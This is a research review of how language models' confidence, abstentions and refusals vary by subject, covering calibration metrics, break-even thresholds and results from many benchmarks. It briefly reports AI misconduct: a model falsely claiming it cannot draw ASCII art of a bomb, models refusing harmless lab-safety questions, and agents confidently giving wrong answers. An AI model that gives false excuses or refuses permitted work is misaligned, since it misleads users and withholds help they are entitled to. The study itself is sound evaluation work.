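# Domain-dependent miscalibration in language model refusals and abstentions

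## Over-claiming, under-claiming and the terms used to measure them

Large language models are better at some subjects than at others, and this does more harm when their confidence does not match their accuracy. The same model can be overconfident in chemistry, so that users trust its wrong answers, and too cautious in history, where it declines questions it would have answered correctly.

*Miscalibration* is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It is domain-dependent when its size or direction differs between domains, which are groups of questions or tasks that share a subject, such as contract law, cell biology or a single programming language. A model *over-claims* in a domain when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, or when it answers questions it should have declined. It *under-claims* when its confidence falls short of its accuracy, or when it declines questions that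 it would have got right often enough to make answering worthwhile. The accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does, and can be calculated once the harms are given numerical values.

### Three ways to decline

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?", and each model invented a different answer. A model that does not know the answer should respond with an *abstention*, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or sufficient certainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle unanswerable questions, has its automatic grader count phrases such as "I don't know" and "I can't say" as abstentions, along with replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without adequate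 caveats. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a reply a *partial abstention* if it disclaims any answer but then gives one. An auditor needs a fixed rule for classifying these replies before counting abstentions.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. The model may be likely to get the answer wrong, or the question may have no answer, because it rests on a false premise (e.g. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?") or asks for something nobody knows. Models can respond fluently to unanswerable questions, so doing well on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize unanswerable ones.

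A *refusal* is a response that declines a request on policy or safety grounds, whether or not the model could answer it. For example, a model may well have the information needed to explain how to build a pipe bomb, but refuse because its developer trained it to withhold that information.

A *capability denial* is a false "I cannot do this". *Won't vs. Can't*, an Anthropic blog post about the company's own Claude models, gives an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The prompt set morality aside and asked only whether the model was "physically" able to draw a particular subject in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). When the subject was a cat, the model answered yes and drew one. When it was a bomb, the model replied that it had no ability to draw with ASCII characters or in any other medium. About three quarters of the subject pairs Anthropic tried split this way, and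 none split the other way. The behaviour needs its own name because the model gave lack of skill as the reason when its answer actually depended on the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do this with ASCII art.

The wording of a reply therefore does not settle what kind of decline it is. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts declined requests into "cannot" and "should not". The "cannot" class covers missing information, missing skills, invalid premises and missing modalities, such as when a text-only model is asked for a photograph. The "should not" class includes privacy, illegality and a developer's own instructions, among others. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since a text-only model that declines a request for a pornographic image has a reason of each sort. Most "cannot" replies honestly report a limit, and the same sentence is capability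 denial only if the model can in fact do the task. Models also claim inability when they respond to dangerous requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to harmful prompts by the reason the model gives, and its categories include claimed inability alongside policy, ethics and no reason at all.

Published terms are also unreliable. *Know Your Limits* defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm, so an "abstention rate" under its definition includes safety refusals that a narrower definition would exclude.

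To identify a capability denial, researchers must also decide what "can do" means, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, sample five answers per question. For open-ended maths, they credit the model with the ability if any of the five is right, and for multiple-choice science they require at least three. The stricter rule guards against luck, because a model that picks at random on a four-option question would pass the any-of-five test about 76% of the time and the three-of-five test about 10%.

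A single decline rate is therefore nearly useless. Suppose a model declines 20 of 100 law questions and 20 of 100 chemistry questions. In law, all 20 are abstentions, and the model gets 3 right when pressed for its best guesses. In chemistry, it refuses 14 harmless questions about laboratory safety on policy grounds, and on the other 6 it says that it cannot balance equations, though it does so without trouble in another session. The rate is 20% in both domains, but the law abstentions mostly reflect good judgement about what the model knows, while the chemistry declines reflect no judgement about its knowledge. Making the model more willing to answer when unsure would worsen its results in law without changing those in chemistry. A benchmark that marks every declined question as wrong would count the 14 refusals as ignorance of chemistry.

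### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is the estimated chance that a model's answer to a given question is right, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. An auditor can ask the model to state its confidence, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does, or use the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, as *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) does. The two numbers can differ for the same answer, so an audit must state which one it uses.

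*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, an auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

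$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 50%, of which 60 are right. Each bin is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin can cancel out. Li, Khandelwal and Guu use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, while Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width plus one for answers given at exactly 100%.

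Michael and colleagues note that ECE doesn't distinguish over-claiming from under-claiming, and they add a measure from psychology that does. This measure, the *signed error*, is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. A model that averages 90% confidence and 70% accuracy in a domain has a signed error of +20 points, which is over-claiming; a negative value is under-claiming. However, opposite errors at different confidence levels cancel. In the 200 answers above, mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the signed error is zero even though confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each bin. The signed error can never exceed ECE in size, and when it is much smaller, the model is over-claiming at some confidence levels and under-claiming at others.

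*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If a model is right at confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong at 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

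A model can have perfect discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its signed error is +47 points. *Recalibration*, which adjusts the scores after training to match observed accuracy, would fix this model by mapping 99% to 100% and 95% to 0%. A second model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Recalibration can't change that, because all the model's answers have the same score.

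Similarly, Yang and colleagues observe that a model deciding only whether to attempt each question can attempt as many as it is able to solve and still choose the wrong ones. If it can solve 82% of a set and attempts a random 82%, it attempts the right number, but only about 70% of its decisions to attempt or skip a question are correct.

*Coverage* and *selective risk* describe a model, or a system around it, that answers only when confidence clears a *threshold*. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of the 60 wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 10%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and how much it improves accuracy depends on discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.5, accuracy generally doesn't improve. Denominators vary between papers. Wagner, for example,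 also reports coverage of correct answers, which is the share of the model's right answers that it actually gives. Coverage alone is not enough to detect under-claiming, because the auditor also needs to know how many of the 40 unanswered questions in the example the model would have got right.

### How errors in two subjects cancel

Li, Khandelwal and Guu warn that calibration over a broad mixture of questions can hide large errors in its parts. They give the example of a model that is overconfident in maths and underconfident in history. Such a model might state 80% confidence on every question in both subjects but answer 65% of the maths questions and 95% of the history questions correctly.

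| | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Signed error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80% | 65% | +15 points | 0.15 |
| History | 80% | 95% | −15 points | 0.15 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

If every answer from a model has a confidence of 80%, and 80% of the answers are right across an even mixture of subjects, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure, is zero. But hardly anyone uses a model on such a mixture. If only 65% of its maths answers are right, a student who uses it for algebra homework gets answers that are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

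The zero is also an accident of the mix. The pooled signed error is the average of the domain errors, weighted by the share of questions from each domain. If 70% of the test were maths, pooled accuracy would be 74% and the model would look 6 points overconfident; at 30% maths it would look 6 points underconfident. Nothing about the model has changed between the two tests. (On a real test the 65% and the 95% would themselves be estimates, with a margin of error that depends on the number of questions.)

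If the bin edges are fixed, pooled ECE can be lower than the weighted average of the domain ECEs but never higher, because pooling can cancel opposite errors but cannot create new ones. A low pooled ECE is therefore only weak evidence that the model is well calibrated in each domain, although a high one is evidence of miscalibration in at least one of them. Errors can also cancel within a domain. A model could score well on "history" while over-claiming on medieval trade and under-claiming on the world wars.

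### When answering pays

Whether 65% is good enough to answer depends on the stakes. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention a. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds a, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. When an abstention is worth nothing (a = 0) and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (c = 1), the break-even probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 at c = 3 and 0.9 at c = 9. If abstaining also carries a penalty, because the user must look elsewhere, a is negative and the break-even probability falls. With a = −0.2 and c = 1, it is 0.4.

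Kalai and colleagues use the same rule to design test scoring. They show that a penalty of L for each error creates the same incentive as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know". Plain accuracy scoring sets both the penalty and the credit to zero, which makes the break-even probability zero too, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. They also cite OpenAI's published preference order, which ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In the formula, that order requires only that a lie between −c and 1, so the break-even probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

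An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the penalty from the threshold, setting it at t/(1 − t) per mistake to make t the break-even probability. It then mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a penalty of 2 puts the break-even probability at two-thirds. Anyone who copied the printed value into a test would tell the model that the threshold was 0.75 but score it as if the threshold were two-thirds.

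The p in the rule is the actual probability of being right. Stated confidence can replace it only where the model is calibrated. If the model were calibrated within every domain and the stakes were the same throughout, one threshold would work for all of them. The maths and history model isn't calibrated in either domain, since its stated confidence is 80% in both. At c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers everything. It gains an average of 0.80 per history question but loses 0.40 per maths question, so it should have abstained on maths. At c = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so the model abstains on everything. This avoids an average loss of 2.50 per maths question but gives up a gain of 0.50 per history question. At c = 1 the model correctly answers everything, so the miscalibration does no harm. Miscalibration leads to the wrong decision only when the break-even probability falls between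 stated confidence and true accuracy, which is between 65% and 80% for maths and between 80% and 95% for history.

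## Evidence that one model errs in both directions, and how much of it is difficulty

The maths and history model above is invented, but real models make the same pair of errors. The fullest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance and gave six sets of English questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right, so they over-claimed by 9 points. The sets differ a great deal, though, as the averages over the 11 models show:

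| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law-school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
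| SAT-EN | Reading questions from the US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |

The overall figures depend on this mix. If each set has equal weight, mean confidence is 80% and accuracy is 73%.

Nine of the 11 models erred in both directions, over-claiming by at least 7 points on BoolQ and under-claiming by at least 6 on SAT-EN. The averages over models therefore don't hide a split between models that always over-claim and models that always under-claim. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, stated 96% confidence on BoolQ and was right 83% of the time, but stated 84% on SAT-EN and was right 98% of the time. The two exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, which over-claimed on every set, and OpenAI's o3, which under-claimed on BoolQ, LSAT-AR, SciQ and SAT-EN.

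HaluEval isn't really comparable with the rest, because its 52% is the share of supplied answers that are true and doesn't measure how hard the task is. A model that could tell true from false perfectly would have averaged 52% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%. Even if it gave every true answer 100%, it must have given the false ones about 91% on average. The prompt may have made the overconfidence worse by telling the models that the supplied answers were their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer more confidence when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's.

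Two exclusions also matter to an auditor. The researchers kept only the questions that every model answered in a readable format, which cut LSAT-AR from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which someone auditing abstention would want to count.

### Confidence that moves too little with difficulty

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while the task stays the same. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could calculate accuracy instead of estimating it from a sample.

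With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. They were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest, although every question was about life expectancy. Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

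Between those two margins, the actual probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46. Confidence that moves in the right direction, but not far enough, is sufficient to produce both errors. Suppose that a model follows one rule in every subject:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.7 + 0.5 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.7)$$

A model might report 80% confidence in biology, where it is right 90% of the time, and 60% in physics, where it is right 50% of the time. It then looks under-confident by 10 points in biology and over-confident by 10 points in physics. It has no bias specific to either subject, and a single correction that doubles the distance of each confidence score from 70% would fix both errors. An auditor who saw only the two signed errors might wrongly conclude that the model has a separate bias in each subject.

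More generally, let confidence equal accuracy at some level m, and let confidence move by k points for every point of accuracy. Then

$$\text{signed error} = (1-k)(m - \text{accuracy}).$$

When k is between 0 and 1, the model over-claims where its accuracy is below m and under-claims where its accuracy is above m. A straight line through the two LifeEval extremes gives a k of about 0.56 and an m of about 66%, fairly close to the values in the invented rule.

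Michael and colleagues attribute the small movement in confidence to its being a noisy signal of accuracy. A model that can only roughly distinguish hard questions from easy ones will give similar confidence figures for both. The maths and history model, with a k of zero, is the extreme case. Its two errors cancelled, so the hard-easy effect can appear in a model with no general tendency to over-claim or under-claim.

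The effect is much stronger in some models than in others. For each model, the researchers regressed over-confidence on question difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best possible score. A slope of 0 means that over-confidence is the same at every difficulty. For a model that guesses near the best possible age, a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.73, while the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17.

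Part of that advantage may be memory. The life tables are public, and when the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning, it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such use and still had a slope of just 0.18, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The hard-easy effect also remained in the 4,188 answers that showed no sign of the tables. (o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41 in that subset, but it had only 36 answers there.)

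Other 2026 studies also found that confidence responds weakly to difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the signed errors of all 12 models were higher on hard tasks than on standard ones. Claude's rose from −2.5 points to +19.6, and GPT's from +10.8 to +37.2. Only Claude's changed sign, because the other 11 models were already over-claiming on the standard tasks. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Confidence is usually higher in subjects where accuracy is higher, as it was across the six domains in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026).

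### Comparing subjects at the same accuracy

If difficulty explains everything, two subjects in which a model is equally accurate should have the same signed error. An auditor can therefore look for pairs of subjects with matching accuracy, or fit a regression that uses all the data:

$$e_{d,l} = \alpha + \beta\,a_{d,l} + \gamma_d + \text{noise}$$

Here $e_{d,l}$ is the signed error in domain d at difficulty level l, $a_{d,l}$ is the accuracy there, and $\gamma_d$ is the bias specific to the domain. One domain is the baseline, with its $\gamma$ set to zero. For the invented rule above, α is 0.35, β is −0.5 and every $\gamma_d$ is zero. The regression requires at least two difficulty levels in some domains. With only one accuracy figure per domain, the $\gamma_d$ terms can fit the data perfectly for any β, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effect of domain.

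Chance can also produce a hard-easy effect. If bad luck lowers a model's measured accuracy in a subject by 5 points, the subject looks harder and the model looks more over-confident in it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then seem to over-claim in its "hard" subjects. A simple remedy is to measure difficulty on half of the questions and the signed error on the other half. LifeEval avoids the problem because its accuracies come from the life tables.

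High accuracy also leaves little room to over-claim. In a subject where a model is right 97% of the time, it can over-claim by at most 3 points, but it can under-claim by far more. Under-claiming in very easy subjects is therefore weak evidence that the model is especially cautious about them.

The published results that come closest to this design are in Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They crossed three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) with three levels (high school, college and expert) and tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The paper doesn't run the matched comparison, but its results allow one. When the models answered a question and stated their confidence together, the cells with similar accuracy came out like this:

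| Model | Subject and level | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | College physics | 53.0% | 32.8 points |
| Llama-3-70B | Expert biology | 54.3% | 29.9 points |
| Llama-3-70B | College chemistry | 56.0% | 29.9 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert biology | 47.1% | 39.9 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High-school physics | 48.7% | 40.9 points |
| GPT-4o | College physics | 67.0% | 25.3 points |
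| GPT-4o | Expert biology | 68.6% | 20.1 points |

In biology, Llama was right 90% of the time at the school and college levels, with an ECE of about 2 points. At the expert level, its accuracy and ECE were both close to those in college physics and chemistry. ECE doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, but Xu and colleagues report over-confidence on the hard questions. If the errors were over-confidence throughout, Llama's mean confidence stayed between 81% and 92% while its accuracy ranged from 31% to 90%. For these models, knowing the subject adds little to a prediction of calibration error once the accuracy is known. This result may not carry over to law or history, because it comes from three natural sciences, which are similar subjects.

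Xu and colleagues also found that how a model is asked for its confidence can change the direction of its error. In another version of the test, the model read ten questions, estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in a separate prompt. This reduced over-confidence on hard questions but raised Llama's ECE in college biology from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Llama's accuracy there was 90%, so over-confidence alone could account for at most 10 points, and the model must have under-claimed on at least some of the questions. An auditor who reports that a model under-claims in biology should also report how they obtained its confidence.

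Programming languages divide a field into much narrower subjects. The 2025 study *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), named after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate it, covers six models and multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The models over-claimed most in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were well calibrated or even under-confident in popular ones such as Python and JavaScript. As evidence that rarity predicts over-confidence, the paper gives a correlation of 0.797 between a language's rarity ranking on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and the models' confidence. But that figure leaves accuracy out, so it doesn't measure over-confidence directly. (The p-value of 0.0013 printed beside it would fit about a dozen languages, not 37.)

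Even the over-claiming in rare languages doesn't show that rarity itself matters, because the models also do badly in those languages. The paper has no comparison at matched accuracy, and it leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. Some of the apparent under-confidence comes from a relative score. The model picks which of two questions it is surer about, and a ranking algorithm turns the picks into numbers from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, so a score below the model's accuracy isn't evidence of under-claiming.

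The same paper offers suggestive evidence at best. Its text describes the effect as "much weaker" when models write code than when they answer multiple-choice questions, but its tables show nearly equal correlations of 0.734 and 0.775. Those correlations are between true performance and the gap between absolute and relative confidence, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. They are also positive, which would mean that models overestimate themselves more where they perform better, the reverse of the effect in the title.

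The per-model figures of Michael and colleagues allow a better test between unlike subjects. Four of their models found the LSAT puzzles easy, so for those models the puzzles and the SAT reading questions have similar accuracy:

| Model | LSAT-AR accuracy | LSAT-AR confidence | SAT-EN accuracy | SAT-EN confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
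| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 88.5% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |

These figures suggest that much of the over-claiming on logic came from difficulty. The four models in the table had an average signed error of −2 points on the puzzles, while the other seven, which solved only 29% to 45% of the same 86 puzzles, averaged +41. Some of that contrast may come from differences between the models, but the subject was the same for all of them.

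They also show that difficulty doesn't explain all of the miscalibration. All four models were more confident on the puzzles than on the reading questions, and their signed errors differed by 7 to 12 points between the two sets. For DeepSeek-R1 the sign changes, from +4.4 to −7.2. The +4.4 is notable even on a test of 86 questions, because confidence of 99.7% implies about 0.25 wrong answers and the model got four wrong.

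Difficulty alone explains the difference between BoolQ and SAT-EN even less well. All 11 models were less accurate on BoolQ, by 8 to 15 points, yet all were more confident on it. If confidence rose even slowly with accuracy, they should have been less confident on BoolQ. Errors in an answer key could explain some of this, since they lower measured accuracy without affecting confidence.

It is much less clear whether the leftover bias comes from the subject. On BoolQ, models give one probability for a true-or-false question. On SAT-EN, they read a passage and give a probability for each of four options, and the task is often to pick the "best" option, so wrong options may seem partly right. Format can't explain all of the bias, because SciQ also has four options and all 11 models were more confident there than on SAT-EN. Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy was 97% or 98% on both, but its stated confidence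 was 92% on SciQ and 84% on SAT-EN. SciQ has no passages, though, so the passages in SAT-EN could explain some of that gap.

There is strong evidence that one model can over-claim on one set of questions and under-claim on another. Difficulty probably accounts for most of the largest gaps, though differences of around 10 points can remain between sets at equal accuracy. The evidence that the subject itself can switch a model between over-claiming and under-claiming is weak, because none of these studies varies the subject while holding both accuracy and format fixed. Xu and colleagues come nearest to doing so, and they find little evidence of such a switch across their three sciences.

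### Tests that found only over-claiming

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found no under-claiming. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. In a longer test, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked through 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success after each step. All ten were over-confident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked.

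In a third experiment, each model could accept or decline nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. The tasks were chosen so that each model had a 50% chance of solving any one of them. Every model still put its chance of success above 50% after seeing its own failures, although some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from the estimates.

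These results fit the hard-easy effect better than they may seem to. Under the invented rule above, a model with a 50% success rate over-claims by 10 points. Barkan and colleagues tested only coding, so they couldn't have seen a model over-claim in one subject and under-claim in another. Their results are still evidence against expecting under-claiming to be common, and an auditor of coding agents should expect persistent over-claiming.

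Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour instead of stated confidence in *Knowing When to Quit*. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and made it harder by increasing the set from three numbers to eight. The five models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and several from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, practically never gave up at any level unless prompted to, and instead produced wrong solutions that often looked valid. This shows a habit of always answering, which a model can have even when its confidence is low. A model that never abstains also cannot under-claim by declining puzzles it could solve.

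The models also erred in the other direction once the prompt encouraged them to give up. Guan and colleagues counted a puzzle as solvable for a model if it was right in more than half of its attempts, which is the break-even probability when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. Qwen3-32B attempted puzzles it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and gave up on puzzles it could solve in 3.4%. Both errors became more common as the puzzles got harder. The share of unsolvable puzzles on which it correctly gave up fell from 100% to 30%, while the share of solvable ones it gave up on rose from zero to 10%. A uniform shift in willingness to answer would have reduced one error and increased the other. The model was worse at telling which of the harder puzzles it could solve, a problem that changing its threshold for answering wouldn't fix.

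### Models released in 2026

Newer models are still miscalibrated, but few tests of them report the direction of the error by subject. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, maths and logic puzzles, asking for confidence both before and after each answer. These are the errors, without their sign:

| Model | When asked | Trivia ECE | Maths ECE | Logic ECE |
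|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Trivia had the smallest error in every row. Answering first greatly reduced GPT-5.4's error on logic but increased Claude's, so which subject looks worst depends partly on whether an auditor asks before or after the model answers. Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, and the calibration pattern largely carried over. Calibration got substantially worse on questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local news, which suggests that missing knowledge harms calibration more than the change of language does.

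*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol each got 97.1% right on a chart-reading quiz, with mean confidence of 89.3% and 97.9%. Fable 5 was therefore underconfident by about 8 points, while GPT-5.6-sol was almost exactly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time at 97.8% confidence. The quiz covers a single task and has only 34 underlying questions, so it can't show that a model is overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another. It does show that two models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence, so an audit of one model can't rely on a correction derived from another.

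*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a model can be over-confident in one domain and under-confident in another. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was under-confident on all four. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely over-confident on the spatial and word questions but slightly under-confident on the unknowable ones.

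That change runs against the hard-easy effect. The human volunteer who took the test did worst on the unknowable questions, getting 28% right, so a model whose confidence falls too little as questions get harder should be overconfident on them. Instead, the better models tended to state 25%, the chance of a blind guess among four options, but were right considerably more often. They seem to have recognised the kind of question and applied a standard low figure to it. With only 50 questions of each kind, Flash-Lite's slight under-confidence could be chance, but the same pattern in several stronger models makes it more believable.

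The benchmark also mixes abstentions with refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored any reply without a readable choice as a random answer at 25% confidence. Most of these replies were to the word questions, and most of those were copyright refusals, in which the model declined to reproduce text from a protected book. The scoring treats a model that refuses as a well-calibrated guesser, even if it could have answered correctly. GPT-5 Nano had the highest share of replies scored this way, at 18.7%.

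## How self-knowledge varies across subjects

The errors in the previous section are gaps between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. A model's discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can also vary by subject. Researchers also call this *metacognition*, a term from psychology, or self-knowledge.

Evidence on how models' self-knowledge varies by subject is recent and limited. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a long review of the field, cites just one study on the question, and that study's author has since dropped its main measure.

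### Thirty-three models on six groups of subjects

The same author later tested many more models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. He sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. For every question, the model chose one of four options and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli computed an AUROC for each model in each group, with these averages:

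| Group | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

In the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, a right answer ranks above a wrong one about three-quarters of the time, counting ties as half, compared with about two-thirds of the time in formal reasoning.

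The top and bottom rankings in this table are fairly reliable, but the middle ones are not. When Cacioli resampled the questions at random 500 times, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each landed in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, the applied group did reliably better than every other group except factual recall, and no other pair of groups differed reliably. The models also agreed only weakly with one another. Social and moral questions came third on average, yet more models had their worst score on them than on any other group.

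Difficulty doesn't explain the ordering in any simple way. The applied questions were the hardest on average, with 82.8% answered correctly, and the humanities questions were the easiest, with 92.2%. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, so a model may have a clearer internal signal of whether it knows the answer, whereas in a formal problem it can reach a wrong result through plausible steps. He didn't test this explanation. The prompt may also contribute, since it asks for the letter first and doesn't tell the model to work through the problem, which probably matters more in formal reasoning than in law.

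### Why one model's profile is unreliable

The Atlas is much weaker on single models, which are what most auditors care about. Cacioli split the questions into random halves, computed each model's six AUROCs on both halves, and correlated the two sets. A real and well-measured profile would give a correlation near 1, but the median was 0.16. A standard correction for the halved number of questions raises it only to 0.27. Overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models between the two halves.

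AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends heavily on the number of wrong answers. Good models make few errors, which makes their AUROC estimates less precise. Across the 198 combinations of model and group, the median number of errors was 20, and 28 combinations had fewer than ten.

A profile can be misleading, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show. The model has the widest spread across subjects in the Atlas, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. Its overall AUROC of 0.712 doesn't reveal this difference. Cacioli argues that the difference can't be sampling noise because the 95% intervals (0.794 to 0.960 and 0.470 to 0.497) are far apart. But the run stopped after 981 questions, and the science figure is based on only seven wrong answers.

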